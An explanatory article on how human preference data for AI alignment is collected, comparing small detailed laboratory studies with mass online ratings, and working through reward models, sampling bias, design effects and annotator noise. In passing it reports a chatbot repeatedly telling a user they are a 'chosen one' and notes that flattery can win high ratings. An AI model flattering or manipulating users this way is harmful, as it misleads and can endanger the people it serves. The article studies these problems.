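# Small detailed studies and mass ratings as sources of human feedback for AI alignment

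## Two ways of collecting human feedback

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text from a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent but not useful, because nothing in this training rewards following instructions. The model can also reproduce toxic, biased and false passages from that writing, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). Developers therefore train the model further by asking people which of its answers they prefer and using these judgments, called *preference data*, to change how it answers. The people who judge the answers are called *annotators*, whether they do so in a laboratory, for a paid platform or while using a chatbot.

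A *detailed study* records much about each participant, including many judgments, how long each one took, where the person looked, and what reasons they gave. *Mass ratings* are quick judgments from a great many people, with little recorded about each person. Detailed studies show more clearly what one person values and how strongly, while mass ratings may reach kinds of people who would never come to a laboratory. With either method, the model learns the preferences of those who answered, to the extent that their answers reveal them, so the choice of method affects whose values an AI system reflects.

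### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

Researchers ask people to compare answers because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer, and because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert gives both reasons in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject. The standard method built on such comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to prefer.

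Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and described the usual method. The developer starts with a model already trained to continue text, often with some extra training on example answers that people wrote. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which is better. Annotators usually compare two answers, though some groups have shown them four and one has shown as many as nine. Most projects don't let annotators say that all the answers are bad.

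Next the developer fits a *reward model*. This is typically a copy of the language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward, as a prediction of how highly people would rate that answer. The annotators never supplied such numbers. They only said "A" or "B", so the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The common rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, call the de facto standard for this purpose. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then the probability that an annotator chooses A is

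P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Equal scores give 50 in 100, a difference of 2 gives 88, and a difference of 3 gives 95.

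Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from recorded choices. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and each choice shifts them towards values that would have made it more probable. The shift is larger when the current scores made the choice less probable. With A one point ahead, a click on A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, and a click on B pulls them together with a strength of 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the pushes and pulls balance at a difference of about 1. Because the reward model works from the text of the answers, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen, which is the main reason to have one.

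That number leaves out a good deal of information. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that a single click records the direction of a preference but not its strength, so someone who finds A slightly clearer and someone who finds B appalling leave the same record. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. Some projects ask for degrees of preference. Lambert describes an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers still reduced the result to "A" or "B" before they trained the reward model. A figure of 73 in 100 could also mean either that everyone wavers or that a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority, which is why one score per answer fails when people differ.

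Annotators take no part in the last step. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times to maximize the predicted reward. The language model therefore learns from a prediction of people's judgments, including its errors. If annotators tended to choose the longer answer, longer answers would score higher and the model would learn to be long-winded.

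Some newer methods leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for instance, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It still needs the same kind of preferences, so the people collecting the data face the same decisions.

### One session of each kind

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, that shows a detailed study in its purest form. Each participant fills in demographic details, acknowledges the payment terms and reads guidelines on what makes a good answer. A researcher checks that the instructions are clear. The participant then sits in front of a 27-inch monitor and follows five points on the screen to calibrate the eye tracker to their gaze, repeating this until the error is as small as it will get.

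The participant then sees a prompt, which they may skip if they know too little about the subject. If they go on, they look at a cross on the screen to check the eye tracker, read and rate two answers in turn, and choose between them. They do this for 30 prompts out of a set of 45. Throughout, the tracker records where the eyes point 60 times a second, along with blinks and pupil size, and another sensor records the electrical activity of the skin. Twenty seconds of reading therefore produces 1,200 gaze positions, compared with a single choice between the answers. Software later matches each pause of the eyes to a word, so the researchers can tell which words held the participant up and for how long.

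Eye tracking takes a lot of work for each participant, and it does not always work. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had to drop two participants because the tracker could not locate their gaze accurately enough, and they ran extra sessions with replacements.

Arena, by contrast, collects votes through a public website for comparing AI models, which was called LMArena until January 2026. According to its November 2026 help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user enters any prompt they like and sees answers from two models whose names are hidden. The user votes for the answer they prefer, and the site then reveals the names. The steps described don't include giving an age, country or reasons for the vote. The votes are used in public rankings of models, and according to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some of the feedback to model developers.

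Many projects fall between these two. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of conversations about personal values and controversial subjects, held between AI models and people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Participants took part remotely, but the task took 70 minutes on average. They first answered a survey about their background and how they thought an AI model should behave, and wrote a short description of their own values. They then held up to six conversations with AI models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. At the end of each conversation, they explained in their own words what had been good or bad about it.

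### How much is known about people, and who they are

The laboratory session and the Arena vote differ in two respects that are easily confused. One is *signal richness*, meaning how much a record reveals about what one person values and how strongly. The other is *representativeness*, meaning how closely the people who gave feedback match the population whose values the collector wants to know. The size of a sample does not by itself show how representative it is. The two are easily confused because laboratory studies tend to collect detailed feedback from a narrow group, while websites tend to collect a little feedback from each of a very large number of people.

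Five collections show how the two methods differ. The sizes below come from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues for OASST-ETC, Kaufmann and colleagues for MultiPref, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) for PRISM and Community Alignment. The size for Arena comes from *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive.

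| Collection | People | Judgments | Judgments per person | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-ETC | 24 | 720 choices | 30 | Holders of at least a Master's degree |
| MultiPref | 227 | 10,461 pairs, four judgments each | about 184 (mean) | Crowdworkers and screened experts |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 19 (median) | Online workers born in 75 countries |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 67 (median) | Paid annotators in five countries |
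| Arena | over 10 million visitors a month | over 82 million votes | unknown | Whoever visits the site |

The number of judgments per person is only a rough guide to how detailed a dataset is. MultiPref has the most comparisons per annotator and records how long each comparison took, but PRISM includes survey profiles and written comments for people who made a tenth as many. In Community Alignment, a dataset released by researchers at Meta, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

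The collections also differ in how many people judge the same item. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two people rated the same item in PRISM. When only one person rates each item, researchers cannot directly observe how much people disagree about it.

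Of the five, the laboratory study has the least varied participants. They averaged about 32 years of age and had all studied at institutions that teach in English. This is a result of how they were recruited, not of there being only 24 of them, and a large collection can have the same fault. The clearest case is HH, Anthropic's early dataset on helpful and harmless answers, which developers have used widely. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in it from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Nobody balanced the group by age, gender or ethnicity, and the published data do not show which annotator made which choice, so despite its size HH is unrepresentative and lacks detail about individual annotators' choices.

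Part of PRISM is a better guide to British and American adults than HH, with a small fraction of the comparisons. It consists of samples from Britain and the United States that Kirk and colleagues matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. They aimed for at least 300 people in each country, the smallest pool for which they could get a statistical guarantee of representativeness. Some mismatch with the census remained, and they corrected for part of it. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced part, compared with the 115 behind HH. PRISM as a whole still leans towards white, Western and educated participants, and everyone in it speaks English.

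A larger sample cannot make up for this. Suppose that exactly half of a country's adults prefer answer A, but 60% of those who enjoy trying out AI models do. A random sample of 300 adults would come within about six percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. Eighty-two million votes from the enthusiasts would come out at almost exactly 60%, and adding more votes from the same group would not bring the result closer to 50%.

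Angelopoulos writes of Arena that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people", and likens it to democracy. The votes represent the people who cast them, but whether they represent anyone else depends on who those people are, which a vote count can't show. The site had also hosted over 700 million conversations by then, more than eight for every vote. Not all of these conversations called for a vote, but the people who voted may well differ from those who chose not to.

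A sample can match a population on some traits and miss it on others, so representativeness is a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues call part of Community Alignment "balanced" because it matches the five countries on age, gender and ethnicity. They reserve "representative" for a separate survey, in which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same countries and matched them on education and region as well. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Quick judgments from many people can therefore be representative too, if researchers recruit participants for that purpose instead of waiting for visitors.

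### Human feedback in 2026

Feedback can also come from another AI model that compares answers in place of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example, a model judges which answer better fits a list of principles written by people. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which AI feedback matched or surpassed human feedback on summaries and dialogue, at far lower cost. But the judging models mostly became good at this by first learning from human feedback, so they may reproduce the original annotators' biases.

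The other alternative is an automatic check, which works where a rule can define what counts as correct. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or test whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, without an annotator judging which answer is preferable. No such rule exists for advice to someone in mourning or a fair account of a political dispute, and it matters most in these cases whose judgment the model learned from.

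The leading developers do not disclose how they mix the three. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Because of the cost, many newcomers use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. Professional workforces still produce preference datasets for the most popular models. A contract of around $500,000 is considered small. The data arrive over perhaps six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early material. They also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

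Collecting human judgments to test models has also become a business. Arena lets users vote on models before their release, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. A developer that uses such votes to choose which version to release is selecting for human preferences, even if the votes never enter the training data.

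## Deciding whose values to estimate and where errors come from

Someone has to decide what feedback data should measure before anyone can call a result an error. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to write up doctors' appointments, and the developer wants to know which of two styles of note is better. The doctors who use the tool may prefer short notes, while the patients, whose records it writes, may prefer full ones. A doctor might also pick the short note at a glance but the full one after checking both for mistakes. These results could differ even if everyone is sincere and the developer records every choice correctly.

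That decision covers both the *target population*, meaning the people whose values the collector wants to estimate, and the kind of judgment to collect from them, such as a first reaction or a considered view. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method as treating annotators as interchangeable and relying on the trained model to generalize from them to a broader population of users. Using this method means choosing users as the target population.

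Collecting more data cannot settle whose values to estimate, because larger samples only give more precise estimates of what each group wants. Designers cannot settle it by a vote either, as Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, because a vote on who may vote already requires a list of voters. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

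### Users, citizens or the people affected

The case for estimating users' values is strongest when an answer matters mainly to the person who asked. Users know what they wanted, and they find out whether the answer worked. Someone who has never programmed can contribute little to judging which of two explanations of code is clearer. Users are also the easiest group for developers to reach.

They are a poor guide to everyone else, though. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports on an August workshop about public feedback on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where Emma Pierson showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative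 views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. These polls measured attitudes toward AI in general, so they don't prove that the two groups would choose different answers from a chatbot, but it would be rash to assume that they would agree.

The case for asking citizens is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A model that answers questions about elections or vaccines can affect people who never use it, and its programmers have no better claim than anyone else to decide how it should answer. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which draw their members by lot under quotas. The developer either trains only on feedback from a panel that matches the population,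 or keeps all the annotators and weights each by the probability that the lottery would have picked them. However, most members of a national panel may know little about the system, and they can outvote a small group that bears most of the consequences.

That small group is the reason to ask the people affected. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose letting people report harm from an AI system already in use. They describe three possible groups of reporters: users alone, users and their friends and family, or users and everyone else the system affects, such as the patients of a doctor who uses it. They argue that consent has to continue for as long as a system has power over people, so consulting them once before release is not enough. In one of their sample reports, someone says a chatbot has been telling their partner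 for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one", in answers the partner might well have rated highly.

The limits of the affected group are hard to define. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers, who benefit from speed, while the pollution affects everyone else. By the same reasoning, the group includes future generations, who cannot answer a survey, and arguably animals. Nobody has a list of everyone affected to sample from, so a collector who chooses this target will usually have to approximate it.

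Dai sorts the possible publics by how researchers hear from them. Chat logs and online posts show users in their real setting, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Study participants and poll respondents answer the questions that researchers want to ask, but in an artificial setting. Another speaker, Serina Chang, described this as a direct trade of naturalism for control. Academic studies on Prolific typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the people at the workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part. A third way is to accept reports from anyone who wants to make one, which includes people whom no researcher thought to recruit but leaves them to select themselves. Dai doesn't settle on one public, and argues that the choice also determines which concerns count as important. That is a good reason to ask users about a coding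 assistant, and to ask loan applicants about a tool that scores their applications, which they may never see.

### A first reaction or a considered judgment

Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from this person's driving would go fast, but one that asked the person how it ought to drive would save energy. Either the driving or the answer could arguably reflect the person's true view.

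Chatbot ratings show a similar gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they then rated 29,347 answers. The survey asked about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but length, formatting and refusal language, which it did not ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the researchers' text-based proxies for the surveyed qualities. The stated priorities did have some bearing on what participants preferred, since those who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it. Still, a developer who trained on the stated priorities would be aiming at something different from one who trained on the ratings.

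There is a good case for measuring first reactions. People often read a chatbot's answer once and move on, so quick judgments resemble ordinary use. Quick judgments also leave researchers less room to steer the result. And for some qualities, such as whether a joke is funny, further thought reveals little more.

An invented fact can look convincing until someone checks it, and flattery is pleasant at first. When an answer has consequences after the conversation ends, a judgment the person would stand by later seems a better target than their first reaction. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that annotation software should help people identify the considerations behind a preference and reflect on them as they work. In its user study, participants considered a request that annotators were known to disagree about, and wrote down the ideal answer and what an assistant must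 get right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that many annotators may have no settled preference to report.

Considered judgment is a difficult target because its result depends on how people deliberate. Baum notes that groups can fall into groupthink, while philosophers working alone have reasoned their way to conclusions as extreme as the view that having children is wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly points out that if preferences exist at several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. A collector can't remove this difficulty, but can at least specify the procedure, such as ten minutes alone with both answers and permission to look things up. The collector also needs to say which quantity to estimate, because the answer most people prefer may not have the higher *population-average utility*, the mean over people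 of how much better one answer is than the other for each of them.

### Selection bias, measurement bias and chance

Once the collector has chosen whose values to estimate, the estimate can be wrong for three reasons. *Selection bias* arises when the people who answered differ from the target population. *Measurement bias* arises when the recorded answers differ systematically from the judgments the collector wanted. The third reason is chance, which affects which people and answers end up in the sample.

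Survey statisticians study the sources of error in a survey together, as total survey error. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting unrepresentative samples, divides it into errors of representation and errors of measurement. Representation can fail because recruitment misses some people, such as adults without internet access, or because some of those it reaches don't reply. Either failure biases the result only if the missing people hold different views from those who answered.

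Measurement can fail even when everyone answers. Question wording is a familiar cause. Roser notes that many people choose a middle option when offered one, as 37% did in the Pew survey. An annotation screen with no button for "equally good" forces such people to pick a side. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a less visible cause, which is that changes in an annotator's state during the work may systematically distort their choices. Tiredness could be one such change. A hasty choice is an error if the goal is to measure considered views, but not if the goal is to measure first reactions.

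Collecting more data reliably reduces only random error, which halves when the number of independent answers quadruples. Selection bias and measurement bias can stay just as large.

### How a million ratings can be worth 400

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a large sample loses when the people in it selected themselves. For any sample, the difference between its average and the population's average is

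error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinion varies across the population, and it is 0.5 when people split evenly between yes and no. The correlation ρ is between whether people answer and what they think. It is zero if people with different opinions are equally likely to answer, positive if those in favour are more likely to answer, and negative if they are less likely. The identity is algebraic and holds exactly. It assumes that the recorded answers can be trusted, so in this form it covers selection and chance but not measurement bias.

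Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, half of whom like a new style of answer. If one million users rate it, f is 0.01 and the square root is about 9.95. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so estimated approval is 52.5% instead of 50%. This happens when 525,000 of the 50 million users who like the style rate it, compared with 475,000 of the 50 million who don't, a difference of one person per thousand.

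A random sample also has an error, typically 0.5/√n for an evenly split question, where n is the number of people. This error is 0.025 when n is about 400, so the million ratings carry as much information about this question as 400 randomly chosen users would. The usual formula for a margin of error leaves out ρ and would give 52.5% plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. Such false confidence grows with the size of the dataset, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

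The value of 0.005 comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Meng compared a large political survey with the result and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of those eligible to vote, gave an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. Chatbot ratings could have a larger or smaller ρ. The collector can't calculate it from the ratings alone, because they include nobody who didn't answer.

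A second million ratings would reduce the error to about 1.7 points if ρ stayed at 0.005. But if the new raters split in the same proportions as before, with 21 who like the style for every 19 who don't, ρ would rise to about 0.007 and the error would remain 2.5 points. Simply leaving a website's voting page open for longer would probably produce something closer to the second result.

Size does help once the data cover most of the population. Meng compared records covering 80% of a population with a random survey that approached 1% and got replies from 60% of the people approached. The records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, that limit falls to about 13 times. A company with ratings from 80% of its users could therefore learn a good deal about them, though not about anyone else.

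### The American vaccine surveys of 2021

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 2021 count of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose to test three online surveys that had asked people whether they were vaccinated. Few opinions can be checked against the truth in this way.

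| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points |

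The smallest survey came closest. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the two large surveys' intervals were so narrow that they almost always missed it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week of Delphi–Facebook data in April was only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 adults.

Education was part of the reason. Adults with no schooling beyond high school made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Delphi–Facebook sample, even after its organizers weighted the answers by age and gender, and these adults were less likely to be vaccinated. But weighting by education would not have been enough. The Household Pulse weighted by both education and race, and its estimate was still off by more than ten points. Ipsos put more work into recruitment and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.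 One round included only 21 of these members, but without them the estimate would have been half a point further off.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more surveys of small to medium size, and two of them also missed the official figure. They calculated ρ from the total error, so their values of ρ include any measurement bias, such as people wrongly saying they were vaccinated. The 17-point error was found only because of the CDC's count. No agency counts how many people would prefer a chatbot's answer, so an error of that size in a preference dataset could go unnoticed.

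### Why 400 judgments can count as 138

Chance has a complication of its own when each person gives many judgments. Someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next, so a second judgment from the same person adds less than a judgment from somebody new. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The number of judgments has to be divided by the *design effect*:

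design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of judgments from each person. If 20 people each judge 20 answers and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 400 judgments then count as 400/2.9, or about 138 independent ones. With an ICC of 0 they would count as 400, and with an ICC of 1, where each person always gives the same verdict, they would count as 20.

The correction matters most for datasets in which a few people did most of the work, such as Anthropic's HH. If the ICC were also 0.1 in HH, the design effect would be about 148, and the 169,352 comparisons would count as roughly 1,140 independent ones. The formula accounts only for chance error and does not correct for asking the wrong people.

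### An invented example with two sources

In this invented example, a developer wants to know how often adults in one country, on careful thought, find it acceptable for an answer to suggest a treatment without first telling the user to see a doctor. The true figure is 50%, but the developer doesn't know this and collects data in two ways. In a laboratory, 20 students each think carefully about 20 such answers. On a website, 10,000 people each give one quick rating. If the developer could repeat each collection many times, the laboratory results would average 42% and the website results 62%.

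| Source | Average result | Bias | Chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students, 20 careful judgments each | 42% | −8 points | 4.2 points | 9 points |
| 10,000 people, one quick rating each | 62% | +12 points | 0.5 points | 12 points |

The chance column gives the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average result and n is the number of independent judgments. For the students, an ICC of 0.1 makes n 138, so the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/138), or 4.2 points. For the crowd, n is 10,000 and the standard error is 0.5 points. Chance sometimes adds to the bias and sometimes offsets it, so the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is √(8² + 4.2²), or about 9 points, for the students and √(12² + 0.5²), or about 12 points, for the crowd.

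Neither figure is good, since a random sample of about 31 adults, each giving one careful judgment, would be as accurate as the laboratory, and about 17 would match the crowd. Ten times as many students would reduce the laboratory's error only from 9 points to about 8, and a crowd of a million would still be off by 12. The students' bias comes from who they are, since they gave the careful judgment that the developer wanted. The crowd's bias could come from who visits the website, from haste, or from both, and the developer can't tell from the 62% how much each contributes. Averaging the two sources gives 52%, which is close to the truth only because the biases in this invented example happen to point in opposite directions. To correct the biases deliberately, the developer would need a *calibration subset*, a small part of the data that people also judge by a more careful method.

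All of these errors would change if the developer chose a different target, even with the same ratings. If the developer were building a tutoring service for students like these 20, the laboratory estimate would have no bias and a typical error of 4.2 points. If the aim were to predict the first reactions of the website's visitors, the crowd's 62% would be accurate to within about half a point.

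## Choosing where to recruit people

University laboratories recruit mostly students, who work in person under supervision. Paid platforms provide adults who complete online tasks for money, usually at home. For nationally representative panels, a survey company chooses people who have agreed to take surveys so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and income. Self-selected users, such as Arena's voters, take part on their own initiative, usually without pay.

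These groups differ in their values, their cost and how noisy their answers are. Noise means choices unrelated to the options, such as clicks by someone who hasn't read them. A noisier but cheaper group is sometimes the better choice, because the same money buys more answers and a large sample can reveal a pattern despite a lot of noise.

### Four games in a laboratory and on two platforms

Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) measured this trade-off in *The Experimenters' Dilemma* by spending about $1,650 on each of three groups: 74 undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, 548 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 385 people on Prolific. Everyone passed a short test on the rules, then played four games once each with an anonymous partner. In every game they chose to cooperate or defect, but the options were labelled A and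 B on screen.

| Your earnings | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dilemma | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
| Mild dilemma | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
| First easy game | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| Second easy game | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

In the easy games, cooperating earns you more whatever your partner does, and it also raises your combined earnings. Neither a selfish person nor a generous one has a reason to defect, so anyone who defects probably wasn't paying attention. Among the students, 10.8% defected in at least one easy game, compared with 12.2% of people on Prolific and 36.9% of MTurk workers.

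These shares understate the noise, because a person who picks at random cooperates in both easy games a quarter of the time. Dividing the students' 10.8% by three quarters gives about 14% who chose at random. Gupta and colleagues also changed which option came first, and estimated that 8% of MTurk workers simply took the first one. They estimated total noisy behaviour at 60% on MTurk, 19% on Prolific and 14% in the laboratory. Each participant cost $3.01 on MTurk, $4.36 on Prolific and $22.08 in the laboratory, so Prolific came close to the laboratory's quality at a fifth of the price.

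The two dilemmas tested whether each group could reveal a known effect. In both, defecting earns each player more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The temptation to defect is weaker in the mild dilemma, and earlier laboratory results suggested that cooperation should rise from about 48% in the sharp dilemma to 65% in the mild one. The chance that a study will detect such an effect is its *statistical power*. Noise reduces power because it pulls every result towards a coin toss:

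observed rate = noise × 0.5 + (1 − noise) × true rate

Noise shrinks a rise of 17 percentage points to about 15 in the laboratory, 14 on Prolific and 7 on MTurk. But the same budget buys larger samples online, which more than make up for the extra noise. Gupta and colleagues calculated that if noise were the only difference between the groups, that budget would give a statistical power of 75% in the laboratory, 88% on MTurk and 99.7% on Prolific.

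Only the students showed the expected rise. Cooperation on Prolific went from 57% to 58%, and on MTurk it fell slightly. The people on Prolific had mostly understood the games, but they were more inclined to cooperate regardless of the payoffs. 42% of them cooperated in all four games, compared with 28% of the students, and only 11% defected in the sharp dilemma and cooperated everywhere else, compared with 19% of the students. The laboratory had the most statistical power in the main comparison, despite having the fewest people, because its participants responded most to the change in payoffs.

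Gupta and colleagues then recruited another 125 people on Prolific and added two dilemmas with a stronger temptation to defect. Cooperation was 32% in the dilemma with the strongest temptation and 58% in the one with the weakest. This gap of 26 points was about half of what they expected from students, but it was large enough to make Prolific the less expensive option now. They estimated that a study with 95% power would cost $379 on Prolific and $484 in a laboratory.

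The small response online may be partly due to lower stakes. Students were certain to be paid for one of the games, while online participants had only a 10% chance, so the same change in payoffs was worth a tenth as much to them on average. The $22 price leaves out the cost of setting up a laboratory, and including it would favour the platforms further.

### Students, online workers and the wider public

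*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared a sample of the general public, which Gupta and colleagues lacked, with MTurk workers and undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Participants took a paid survey of about half an hour in which they divided money, took gambles, played games and solved puzzles. The figures below come from Snowberg and Yariv's 2018 working paper, which covered 819 of the 899 undergraduates at Caltech, 995 American MTurk workers, and 1,001 people who matched the US population on age, income and gender.

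| Average result | Students | MTurk | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| Defected in a prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Tokens put into a risky project, out of 100 | 59 | 44 | 46 |
| Trick reasoning questions answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.46 |

On most measures the students were at one extreme and the representative sample at the other. Students were less generous, readier to take risks and better at puzzles. But part of the gap in generosity came from practice. Many students had taken earlier versions of the survey, and when they first took it, in 2013, they gave about as much as the MTurk workers. This matters when collecting feedback from experienced annotators, because people may change their answers as they get used to a task.

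The correlations between these behaviours differed much less across the samples than the averages did. In all three samples, for instance, people who gave more to a stranger defected less often. Snowberg and Yariv examined 55 such correlations, and two samples showed statistically significant results in opposite directions for only 7% of them. In most of the other disagreements, a correlation was clear among the students but too weak to detect elsewhere. Answers from the MTurk and representative samples were noisier, which makes real correlations look weaker.

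About 100 of the students retook the survey in a laboratory, with the researchers in the room, and answered almost exactly as they had on their own, except that they gave away less money and scored higher on the puzzles. Students who retook it outside the laboratory changed in the same ways. This makes it more likely that the students in Pittsburgh differed from the people on Prolific because of who they were rather than because they sat in a laboratory. It cannot show whether people behave differently just because they know they are in a study, since everyone knew that.

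Caltech students who volunteered for experiments were slightly less generous, slightly more cautious about risk and slightly more likely to lie than those who didn't. A laboratory at Caltech therefore gives a fair picture of Caltech students, but it is a mistake to treat them as representative of the public.

### Levels and contrasts

Whether that error matters depends on whether the collector wants to measure a *level* or a *contrast*. A level is how common or how strong a view is, such as the share of adults who would accept medical advice from a chatbot. A contrast is the difference a change makes, such as whether a warning makes the advice more acceptable. Someone who scores every answer ten points too high distorts the level but not the contrast, because the extra ten points cancel out.

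The averages in the table matter most for estimating levels. A collector who used Caltech students to estimate how generous Americans are would be off by 25 tokens out of 100, however many students took part. A representative sample is the obvious choice and need not be expensive. Snowberg and Yariv paid about $13 per person for theirs, compared with $10.50 on MTurk before Amazon's fees and $29 for the students.

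The similar correlations suggest that students will usually show the right direction for a contrast, but the size of the effect may differ in other groups. In the mild and sharp dilemmas, students changed their behaviour and people on Prolific hardly did, although most of the Prolific participants were paying attention. The laboratory's extra statistical power helps a researcher find out whether an effect exists, but it doesn't make the students' response a good estimate of anyone else's. It could also lead a developer to build in a distinction that most users don't care about.

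Preference data involve both contrasts and levels. One person's choice between answers A and B is a contrast, but a reward model learns from the share of people who choose A, which is a level. If 73 in 100 attentive people would choose A, the Bradley–Terry model puts A one point ahead. With as much noise as Gupta and colleagues found on MTurk, only 59 in 100 would choose A, and its lead would shrink to 0.4 points. With as much noise as on Prolific or in the laboratory, the lead would be about 0.8 points.

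If some annotators click at random, A still comes out ahead of B, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the difference between them. Annotators who tend to click the first option can reverse the order, unless the collector shuffles the positions. Recruiting people who really prefer B can also reverse it, and screening out careless annotators won't fix that.

### Data quality on platforms in 2025 and 2026

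Gupta and colleagues ran their study before chatbots could do people's paid tasks for them, so their noise rates are a rough guide at best. More recent projects give some idea of quality on current platforms. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited between 690 and 750 people on Prolific to judge whether AI-generated images were harmful. Attention checks identified roughly one in ten as low-quality raters, and removing them left 637 people in the main analysis.

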